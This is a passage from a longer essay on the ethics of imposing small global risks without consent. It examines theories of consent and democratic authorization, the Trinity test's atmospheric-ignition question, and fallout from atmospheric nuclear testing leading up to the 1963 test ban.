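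Replying to the veto objection in 2009, the philosopher Jukka Varelius argued that a veto is sometimes appropriate even in collective decisions. Where it is not, he argued, each person should have decision power in proportion to her stake. For example, someone should not be able to veto the use of land that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive. This is a sensible way to share power, but it answers Hansson only by changing what consent means, since a person whose interests are outweighed has had a say but has not agreed. It also helps little with a risk to all of humanity, where everyone has the same vital interest at stake. Either everyone gets a veto, which restores the stalemate, or everyone gets roughly one vote. Varelius's approach also doesn't answer Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, since people can vote on a finished proposal as easily as they can sign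 one.

### Silence and imagined agreement

People can agree without saying so. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has consented to a blood test. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts silence or inaction as tacit consent only if it amounts to a morally significant choice in a clear situation without coercion. A person must therefore understand what their silence will mean and have some way to refuse.

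David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to a danger to the whole planet has even less chance of leaving.

A laboratory could try to give people a way to refuse by announcing the experiment in every major language, opening a register of objections for a year and treating everyone who did not sign as having agreed. Many people would never hear of it. Even if everyone did, the laboratory would have to decide what effect an objection has. If one objection stops the experiment, each person again has a veto. If objections have no effect, it is hard to see how staying silent could be a choice, since objecting would have led to the same result.

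Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, so it does not require them to have heard of the experiment. Doctors rely on something like it when they give blood to an unconscious patient whose wishes they do not know. They cannot ask her, waiting may kill her, and the treatment is for her own benefit. None of these reasons applies to the laboratory, which has time to ask people who are awake, most of whom would gain almost nothing from the experiment.

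The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have sold you my painting for $100 last week, you may not take it today and leave me $100. Imagining agreement can still help us see whether a risk is reasonable, but any justification then comes from the reasons for taking the risk, not from the agreement.

The answer also depends on what we assume a reasonable person values. If she cares about her own lifespan and her phone, she may accept the battery and the ten-cent risk. If she thinks the end of humanity would be far worse than 8 billion separate deaths, she will probably refuse. *Risk Ethics*, the encyclopedia article, concludes that none of the ideal choices contract theorists have constructed makes judgments about risk less dependent on controversial values. Medicine avoids this difficulty because the actual patient's decision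 overrides what a reasonable patient would choose. The fact that most people would accept a blood transfusion doesn't give doctors the right to force one on a Jehovah's Witness. It isn't obvious that they would have that right even if an algorithm could reliably predict which treatments a patient would later be glad of.

### Paying before or after

Compensation after a catastrophe faces a gap in the law as well as a lack of survivors to pay. *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson's 2009 article about lawsuits against CERN's largest collider, points out that American tort law generally awards nothing for death itself. Relatives may recover for their own losses, and the dead person's estate may recover for suffering before the death. But someone who negligently and instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will usually owe nothing.

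If everyone died at once, there would be no bereaved relatives and no suffering beforehand, so by this reasoning the damage from destroying the Earth might be zero. Johnson argues that this shows the usual legal and economic tools fail when applied to the end of the world, not that courts should reason this way. One consequence is that the threat of a lawsuit gives a laboratory no extra reason to prevent an accident that would destroy the Earth, although it does give a factory owner a reason to prevent small accidents.

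Paying in advance avoids the problem of survivors but requires a price. Johnson discusses an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner. Wages for dangerous jobs suggest that workers value their own lives at around $5 million. Posner reasoned that people ask for disproportionately little to accept very small risks, and he used $50,000 per life for a collider disaster. The choice makes a large difference. For a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people, which is eight expected deaths, the total payment would be:

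8 × $5,000,000 = $40 million

8 × $50,000 = $400,000

Johnson objects that a life is not worth less because the danger to it is improbable. At Posner's price, endangering all of humanity would cost about as much as a house. Johnson thinks people who demand little money to accept tiny risks are valuing risk irrationally, so the calculation should not use their valuations.

The laboratory or a court would set the price, whatever the amount. A person who receives half a cent and cannot return it has not agreed to sell anything. Advance payment may help make an exchange of risks fair, but it is not evidence that anyone accepted the exchange.

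### Permission from a state

A state can authorize a risk on behalf of its citizens, and this requires far less of each person than the informed consent a hospital needs before treating a patient. According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2011), voters rarely choose a particular policy. They choose between candidates who support different bundles of policies, and they may vote without knowing who the other candidate is.

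Philosophers have offered several reasons why a citizen who voted against the experiment should have to accept it. John Locke argued that people who join a political community agree to be bound by its majority, though few people ever explicitly join one. H. L. A. Hart appealed to fairness. If I benefit when others restrict themselves by obeying common rules, I owe them the same restraint. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano's answer seems best for this purpose. He argues that people disagree about what is right but often need a single common policy, and that an equal vote publicly treats them as equals. A citizen who overrides the result therefore puts her judgment above everyone else's.

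None of this clearly applies to a foreigner. She has not joined the state that approved the experiment. She may benefit from the science, but she does not take part in a scheme of shared rules with that state's citizens. Above all, she had no vote, so the result does not treat her as an equal. Countries affect foreigners all the time, by changing interest rates or building airports near a border, and nobody thinks each decision requires a foreign vote. A defender could cite these cases, but they show only that foreigners must put up with some effects of other countries' decisions, not that those countries have a general right to risk foreigners' lives.

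Even within the country that authorizes the risk, a majority vote carries less authority than usual. Losing a vote is tolerable partly because the losers can win the next one and reverse the policy. If the majority accepts a risk of extinction, the losers may never get that chance.

A treaty might extend authorization across borders, with each government agreeing for its own people. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, every government would have a veto. If each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about one in seven. Unanimity is still far more likely among governments than among 8 billion individuals, but some governments do not answer to the people they govern, so their agreement is weak evidence of what those people would accept.

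### Giving a say to everyone affected

Another way to include foreigners is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, discussed it in 1970 as a general answer to who should take part in a government. Frederick Whelan described in 1983 how the principle is circular. We need to know whom a decision will affect before we can say who should make it, but whom it affects depends on what the people making it choose. Robert Goodin replied in 2007 that the principle should include everyone who might possibly be affected. He accepted that this would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything.

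That sounds absurd for a decision about parking, but it is a plausible account of who should be asked about an experiment that might kill everybody. The circularity also disappears, because everyone is exposed as soon as the experiment is a real option. But almost any act has some remote chance of leading to disaster, so the principle needs a threshold, and we have already seen how hard it is to find one.

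Nozick thought that being affected by a decision did not entitle people to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all four, but they do not get to vote on whom she marries. The example is convincing because she is deciding about her own life, so it does little to defend a laboratory that puts everyone else's lives at risk.

People also disagree about how much say each person should have. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have argued that it should be proportional to the person's stake. This could reverse the result of a vote on the battery experiment. With one vote each, and everyone voting for their own net benefit, the experiment loses by 7 billion to 1 billion. If we weight votes by the money each person stands to gain or lose, the 1 billion people in the battery countries have a combined weight of $1.9 billion against $630 million for everyone else,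 so it passes. Measuring stakes in money brings back the adding-up that Hansson objected to. Measuring them by more basic needs would give a phone battery less weight, but someone would first have to choose the scale.

Equal votes could also let a majority impose the risk on a minority. If the battery countries held 5 billion people instead of 1 billion, they could outvote the rest of the world and impose the risk on 3 billion people who gained almost nothing. A world vote would therefore still need to be combined with a fair exchange of risks.

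There is no world electorate. The United Nations General Assembly gives one vote to each state, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Global consultation is easier to arrange than a global vote because it requires no agreement on how to allocate votes. If it comes early enough, it may also reveal errors and alternatives that the laboratory has missed. But people have not authorized the risk if the laboratory consults them and then ignores what they say.

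### People who cannot be asked yet

Some writers on heritable genetic engineering have appealed to the consent of future generations. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, regards the debate as philosophically confused and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. That seems right about consent, because if we treated future people's inability to consent as a refusal, we could not build a city or even have children. But future people still have interests, which living people can try to represent.

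One model is a trustee, who manages something for another person's benefit. The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss has argued that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones. A trustee can speak with some confidence about needs that future people will almost certainly have, such as clean water and freedom from radiation sickness, but knows much less about their opinions. People in 300 years might gladly have accepted a small risk for the sake of knowledge, or they might be appalled that anyone considered it, and they cannot dismiss a trustee who misjudges them.

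The risk of extinction complicates the job of a representative for future people. If she represents only people who will exist whatever we do, she may have nobody to represent, because the experiment could prevent any future people from existing. If she also represents people who might never exist, she has to take a side in the dispute over whether never being born is a loss.

A few countries have tried a more modest version, the ombudsperson. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, which those bodies may reject if they give reasons. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 but reduced the post to a deputy's position from 2012. Such an office can force a government to explain itself, but it cannot easily stop a dangerous project, and the politicians it annoys can weaken it.

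Constitutional limits are harder to remove. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court relied on the freedoms of living complainants, some of them very young. It held that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights, so the case needed living claimants. A constitution also binds only one country, and its drafters may not have foreseen the danger.

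The Norwegian political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed letting one-third of a legislature delay a bill until after an election, or demand a referendum, when the bill might seriously harm later generations. This would give objectors real power without a permanent veto, but only if a third of today's legislators cared enough to use it.

### Tests for a decision

Nothing on offer gives humanity the control that a patient has over her own operation, but institutions can do much better or worse than one another. Urgency may excuse some failures, as it would if the asteroid were a week away. Otherwise, a decision to take a small risk for everyone has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these conditions it meets:

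1. The decider published the risk, and the reasons to doubt its own estimate, early enough for outsiders to check them.
2. People exposed to the risk, or their representatives, could influence the plan while alternatives were still open.
3. Someone who did not stand to gain from going ahead had the power to stop it.
4. A body entitled to decide for its members approved this particular risk, and did not merely approve a budget that happened to pay for it.
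5. People outside that body's territory had a vote, a government that could refuse for them, or at least a hearing.
6. The people exposed could expect a fair share of the benefits, or received payment in advance.
7. Someone had the job of speaking for future people, and had enough power to delay the decision.

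## The Trinity test: a secret decision in wartime

The Manhattan Project met almost none of these conditions when it exploded the first atomic bomb, though it had a better excuse than most institutions would have. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 in the morning on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, some of the project's physicists had wondered whether such an explosion could set fire to the air.

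### Could the air burn?

The question came up in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, was discussing a hydrogen bomb with a small group of physicists. In such a bomb, the heat of a fission explosion would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan. According to Horgan's transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller came in one day and asked about the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy.

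Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was soon convinced, but Teller later had Emil Konopinski, another physicist at Los Alamos, examine the question more thoroughly.

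The fire could spread only if fusion in each newly heated region of air released energy faster than the region lost it. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret report dated 1946.

The three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy that fusion would release. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. Nobody had measured how often such collisions lead to fusion, so in one calculation the physicists assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most dangerous one they could identify.

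The loss came from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is largely transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next region. The loss was larger than even the exaggerated gain at every temperature.

The report's safety factor, the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, fell to only about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air that much, because the products of fusion would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. The physicists considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating it to the dangerous temperature would take roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it underwent fission and all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger sphere, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on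 their way out and carry off still more energy.

Bethe (1946) gave a partly separate argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, where even the more likely reactions take millions of years. Stars keep burning because their radiation escapes slowly, but a small volume of hot air loses its energy almost at once. Bethe treated the comparison only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars depend on theory.

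### What the physicists knew in July 1945

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by mentioning a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable". Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee did some of that work in the 1950s, using a specially built accelerator, and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the three had assumed.

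Häggström, who sees Trinity as a predecessor of today's AI releases, quotes the report's call for further work and says that the project went ahead despite it. But the report came out the year after the test, so nobody in charge of Trinity could have ignored it. The report also dealt with much larger bombs, including the hydrogen bomb that Teller hoped to build.

But these data were also missing in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke say that without them ignition "could not be deemed impossible". Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, and that his only worry on the day was whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, would work. Bethe's position seems stronger. He did not need an exact measurement, because even the strongest reaction that theory allowed would fall short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten. He did need the theory to be right, and he was one of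 the few people who could judge whether it was.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As Kent recounts it, Compton said he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk at Compton's limit would have meant:

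3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which would make the expected number of deaths about 770, but other accounts of the interview give three in a million.

An expected 6,900 deaths is small by the standards of the Second World War, which killed at least 50 million people in six years, or more than 20,000 a day. Someone who counted only expected deaths could therefore have accepted Compton's limit if the bomb was likely to shorten the war by even a day, though that calculation leaves out the people the bomb would kill. The limit is also hard to reconcile with another remark of Compton's, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind, because that remark, read literally, rules out any risk.

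Probably no one calculated the figure. Kent found no basis for a probability in the 1946 report. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that ignition was impossible, and so not a matter of probabilities.

Compton may not even have said it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected an account that made him look reckless. That inference is reasonable, although Compton died in 1962 and had only about three years to object. Even if he did say it, he could have set no limit during the war and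 supplied one in hindsight.

Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If that is right, and Compton did set a limit, he did so without seeing the work that was supposed to show whether the project met it.

### Who knew, and who decided

Perhaps eight physicists heard Teller suggest in Berkeley that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Compton learned of the idea from Oppenheimer, and it later became so familiar at Los Alamos that Enrico Fermi joked about it before the test, offering bets on whether it would happen. Few others could have heard of it, because the army told staff only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the 125,000 people working on the project at its peak did not know they were building a bomb.

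The project's legal authority came from President Franklin Roosevelt, who brought in the army to build the bomb in 1942. A wartime president can plausibly claim the right to develop a weapon, but that right does not extend to risking the atmosphere. No elected body considered that risk. The nearest thing to an outside review was the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson assembled in the spring of 1945 to advise on atomic energy. It had eight civilian members, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but its three scientists were hardly outsiders, since they already knew the project intimately.

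Even Congress could not have decided for everyone, because the United States had about 138 million people, or 6% of the world's population. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) doubts that any one country, let alone a few of its physicists, had the right to judge for everyone whether the checks were careful enough.

### The case for secrecy

The physicists had strong reasons not to ask anyone. German scientists had discovered fission in 1938, and the Americans feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Publishing the ignition question would have revealed to Germany that the United States took the bomb seriously, and Ord counts the feasibility of a bomb among the project's most important secrets. The experts who had studied the danger also thought it physically impossible. If the evidence was as good as Bethe believed, the project did not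 need to ask the world about the atmosphere, just as nobody needs permission to strike a match even if someone once wondered whether it would ignite the sky.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the test, which ended the race with Germany that had justified much of the secrecy. The war with Japan continued and was still killing people every week.

A race is also a poor reason to risk igniting the atmosphere. If a bomb could do that, a German bomb would have done it as surely as an American one, and winning the race would have saved nobody. German leaders had a similar worry. The armaments minister Albert Speer, whom Ord quotes, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and got no final answer. Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire. If the danger had been real, both sides would have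 had a strong reason to stop, but secrecy would have kept them from telling each other. Defenders of the project can fairly answer that its physicists had found no such danger.

So the defence depends mostly on the claim that ignition was impossible, and secrecy made that claim very hard to test because physicists outside the project could not look for mistakes. Secrecy also prevented members of Congress from asking for a delay and foreign governments from protesting. The Nation (2025) recounts a complaint that extreme wartime secrecy had created an "abjectly anti-democratic situation" by denying the public any chance to deliberate. The complaint concerned the bomb's development and use, but it applies at least as well to a danger that would have reached people in neutral countries.

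Ord adds that the scientists were vulnerable to motivated thinking, since the bomb would greatly benefit their country. As a warning, he cites the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which weapons scientists expected to yield 5 megatons. The explosion was three times as powerful as they predicted because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. An error of that size would not have overturned a safety argument with a margin of many powers of ten. But the Bravo scientists had left out an entire reaction, and nobody can know in advance how large an error of that kind will be.

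Some precautions were possible even in secret. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the best possible case against going ahead, and asked a separate group of atomic scientists to analyse the problem independently. It had three years to do this. Bethe provided some check on Teller, but both men worked for the project and neither had the job of stopping it. War may excuse the failure to consult the world, but it is a much weaker excuse for not giving a few outside scientists with security clearance the power to veto the test.

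The bombing of Japan made the weapon's existence public. Bethe published his explanation in March 1946, before the navy's planned tests in the Pacific, and said that every improved bomb would need a new examination. The fuller report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller stayed classified until the 1970s, so other physicists had to wait about thirty years to check it.

### The people downwind

The atmosphere did not burn, but the test exposed people to radiation. The National Security Archive has published documents showing that monitors detected gamma radiation in Santa Fe and as far away as Trinidad, Colorado, 260 miles from the explosion. The levels in those towns were very low, and researchers still dispute how much harm small doses do. People living closer to the site faced greater danger.

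The arguments about nitrogen do not help to justify this exposure. Exploding a nuclear bomb near the ground ordinarily produces radioactive debris, and the people most at risk lived in particular ranch houses. A later Los Alamos review, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* (Reines), assessed the feasibility of further tests partly by their possible effect on American lives, well-being and property.

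Secrecy is also a weaker excuse here. The project could not have obtained informed consent from ranchers without telling them about the bomb, but it could have moved the nearest families away for a few weeks on some pretext. Instead, the army announced afterwards that an ammunition store had exploded, which gave residents no reason to avoid contaminated food or water. These residents shared whatever benefit the bomb brought to other Americans, but they faced a danger that most others did not. Those who eventually qualified for government payments waited decades for them.

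## Atmospheric nuclear testing: how public pressure led to the 1963 treaty

The fallout from Trinity was most dangerous to people who lived near the site. Later tests used much larger bombs, which spread radioactive debris over the whole planet. Scientists disagreed about how many people the radiation would harm.

Governments carried out 543 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation. Together the tests released as much energy as 440 million tonnes of TNT, about 29,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The 25 largest tests produced nearly two-thirds of that energy.

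### How one test reached everybody

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, called fission products, many of which are radioactive. After a test near the ground, about half of the strontium and caesium produced comes down within a few thousand kilometres. A large bomb carries much of the rest into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. The debris can stay there for a year or more and spread around the globe before it sinks into the lower air and falls with rain and snow. UNSCEAR calculates that about 90% of the strontium-90 in global fallout came down from the stratosphere.

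Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. The body treats it much like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cows' milk, and then into children's bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

Carbon-14 lasts far longer, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. It forms when neutrons from the explosion strike nitrogen in the air, and every living thing absorbs it along with ordinary carbon. Even a "clean" hydrogen bomb, designed to produce few fission products, would make plenty of it. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) cites an UNSCEAR estimate that 90% of the total dose from this carbon will come after 2050.

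The world average radiation dose from testing peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts for the year, and had fallen below 0.006 by the 1990s. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of dose that accounts for the biological damage different kinds of radiation do. Natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so fallout added less than 5% even at its peak.

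### Does a tiny dose do any harm?

Large doses of radiation plainly cause cancer. If the harm is proportional to the dose all the way down, small doses cause cancer too, only more rarely, and the number of cases is:

cancers = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

In 1963 there were about 3.2 billion people. The U.S. National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of one sievert, received slowly, gives a person a 5% to 20% chance of cancer. The fallout dose for that one year would then cause:

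3,200,000,000 × 0.00011 × 0.05 = about 18,000 cancers

3,200,000,000 × 0.00011 × 0.20 = about 70,000 cancers

Roughly half of the extra cancers would be fatal at the survival rates the Academies used. But if radiation does no harm below some threshold, and the doses people received were below it, there would be no extra cancers. Counting cases could not settle the matter, because a few tens of thousands of extra cancers would be undetectable among the many millions that occur anyway.

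In June 1958 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design his country's hydrogen bomb, published an estimate that assumed proportional harm. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, calculated that the carbon-14 from one megaton would eventually give each person 0.00075 roentgens, an older unit equal to roughly a hundredth of a sievert. He assumed a future population of 30 billion and one case of hereditary disease for every 10,000 people who received a roentgen. He then tripled the result to allow for cancer and other effects:

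30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.0001 × 3 = 6,750 victims per megaton

Sakharov estimated, after rounding, that carbon-14 would harm 6,600 people per megaton over about 8,000 years. Adding strontium and caesium raised his estimate to about 10,000 per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he thought countries had tested by then. Von Hippel notes that they had actually tested about 95 megatons, which would nearly double the total.

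The American chemist Linus Pauling made similar calculations and included deaths before birth. In a talk to university alumni, Pauling (1959) estimated that tests so far had totaled 150 megatons and predicted that their carbon-14 would harm about two million people. Of these, 275,000 would be children born with serious defects, and most of the others would die before birth or soon after it. Like Sakharov, he expected the population to grow greatly, with births rising to about five times their 1950s level. He reported that three scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American testing, had calculated a total of about one million, half his figure.

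### The case for continuing

Edward Teller, by then the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, preferred to describe the danger of fallout as a risk to one person. In *Life* magazine in February 1958, he and his colleague Albert Latter wrote that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They accepted that, if harm was proportional to dose, the fission products from past tests might cause 10,000 cases of leukaemia and bone cancer. But they compared this with 6 million natural deaths from those diseases over thirty years, and thought the tests could turn out to cause no cases at all. They pointed out that people in Denver, a mile above sea level, receive more cosmic radiation than people in San Francisco but had less leukaemia. This was weak evidence, as they partly conceded, because the cities differ in many other ways.

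Teller went further in a televised debate with Pauling that month, saying that nobody had proved any damage with decent statistics and that small amounts of radioactivity might even be helpful, according to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology. Pauling kept returning to the number of children who would be born with defects, while Teller talked about the Soviet Union and freedom. *The Pauling-Teller Debate* judges that Teller was more persuasive.

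Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a more careful case in a public letter to Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and missionary who had appealed for an end to testing. Libby (1957) compared a child's dose from strontium-90 with the extra cosmic radiation a person would receive by moving from a beach to a hill a few hundred feet high. He granted that testing carried some risk, but thought it much smaller than the risk of leaving free countries without adequate weapons. He wrote, "We accept risk as payment for our pleasures, our comforts, and our material progress."

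These comparisons give an individual good reason not to worry about fallout, but they don't justify exposing billions of people to it, just as the existence of fatal illnesses wouldn't justify a few extra poisonings. Sakharov made this reply to the argument from cosmic rays. He also rejected a comparison with cars, which raise living standards and whose careless drivers can be held responsible in court. Nobody could prove that a particular death came from a nuclear test, so nobody would be held responsible for it, and future generations had no defence against what their ancestors did. Libby's "we" is also hard to accept, because a farmer in a neutral country such as India received strontium-90 in her food without agreeing to the risk.

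Libby's argument about defence deserves more weight. If testing helped to prevent a nuclear war, the Indian farmer benefited too, perhaps greatly. But the United States and the Soviet Union each needed to test for deterrence largely because the other was testing. People in neutral countries were exposed to radiation from both programmes, and would have been better off if both had stopped together.

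Uncertainty about the effects of small doses also did not justify ignoring them. Someone who thought there was an even chance that Teller was right about a threshold below which radiation did no harm should have halved their estimate of the expected deaths, and that estimate would still have been very large.

### Where the evidence stands

Researchers still cannot observe the effects of doses as small as those from global fallout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Health Impacts of Radiation Exposure* cites the World Health Organization's finding that cancer increased significantly among atomic bomb survivors who received more than 100 millisieverts, which is about 900 times the average fallout dose in 1963. INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers who had received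 less than 100 millisieverts. This is evidence against a threshold for harm near 100 millisieverts, but a much lower threshold remains possible.

Von Hippel rechecks Sakharov's estimate using figures from the National Academies, which assume that harm is proportional to dose. UNSCEAR estimates the dose from carbon-14 at 2.6 millisieverts for each of 10 billion people, added up over thousands of years, which implies between 1.3 and 5.2 million cancers. Sakharov's method, applied to carbon-14 from all 440 megatons, gives about 3 million serious health effects. The results agree partly by luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many people as UNSCEAR did but put the risk of cancer several times too low. He and Pauling also seem to have worried too much about inherited disease, which researchers have not been able to demonstrate among the children of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors.

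| Estimate | Tests counted | People harmed | Per megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakharov, all fallout | 50 megatons | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Pauling, carbon-14 | 150 megatons | about 2 million | about 13,000 |
| Atomic Energy Commission scientists, carbon-14 | 150 megatons | about 1 million | about 7,000 |
| von Hippel, carbon-14 | 440 megatons | 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers | 3,000 to 12,000 |

The estimates count different harms, and all of them depend on guesses about people who will live thousands of years from now. Better medicine could save many of them. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels also dilutes the carbon-14, which lowers the dose, and neither Sakharov nor UNSCEAR allowed for this. ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, cites a projection of at least four million early deaths from all atmospheric tests. That looks high, because the National Academies' figures imply at most about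 three million cancer deaths if half the cancers are fatal, even with the fission products included. However, the projection cited by ICAN also includes deaths from other illnesses.

### How fallout became a public issue

Most people first heard about fallout because of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls, where 64 islanders received about 175 roentgens each, more than 10,000 times the world average dose from fallout in 1963. Ash also fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Contaminated tuna reached Japanese markets, and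 more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders also petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions but let the testing continue. Makhijani and Ruff (2024) observe that governments mostly tested in colonies, former colonies or the territories of ethnic minorities, including Aboriginal land in Australia and Western Shoshone land in Nevada. The people who faced the highest doses therefore tended to have the least influence over the governments responsible.

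In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up UNSCEAR to collect measurements from many countries. This gave governments without nuclear weapons a source of information that the testing countries did not control. Independent scientists could also use the Atomic Energy Commission's data against it. Libby had dismissed carbon-14 as insignificant, but in March 1958 he gave a figure for the amount produced per megaton that was about seven times the one he had published for a pure fission bomb in 1956. EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout* reports that Pauling cited this speech in his campaign.

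In January 1958, Pauling presented the UN with a petition against testing signed by some 9,000 scientists from 43 countries, and the number of signatures later passed 11,000. The petition showed that many scientists opposed the tests, though probably few of those who signed were experts on radiation.

In St. Louis, scientists and other residents decided to measure the exposure themselves. In August 1958, the biochemist Herman Kalckar had suggested that researchers around the world test children's milk teeth, which retain strontium-90 absorbed as the teeth formed. That December a local group, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began the Baby Tooth Survey under the physician Louise Reiss. The committee's booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* describes how volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores and collected 10,000 teeth in a single month in 1960. Children who sent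 in a tooth got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A laboratory at Washington University analyzed the teeth with a federal grant of $197,454.

The survey collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, it suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That figure cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty, because children do not start losing their milk teeth until about age six. The results available before the treaty came from children born in the early 1950s and already showed strontium-90 rising. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that the survey's information went to President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, although Kennedy already wanted a test ban.

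The survey measured how much strontium children had absorbed, but its organizers did not follow up the donors' health. It therefore could not show whether the strontium made them ill, or resolve the argument between Pauling and Teller. Researchers at Harvard have recently begun a study using the surviving teeth.

### From moratorium to treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They could not agree on how to detect cheating. Instruments of the time could detect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders saw this as a cover for spying. By early 1963 they were willing to accept two or three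 inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven.

The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a confrontation over Berlin. The United States soon followed. Von Hippel calculates that the two countries released 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, or 60% of the yield of all atmospheric tests. When Sakharov told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

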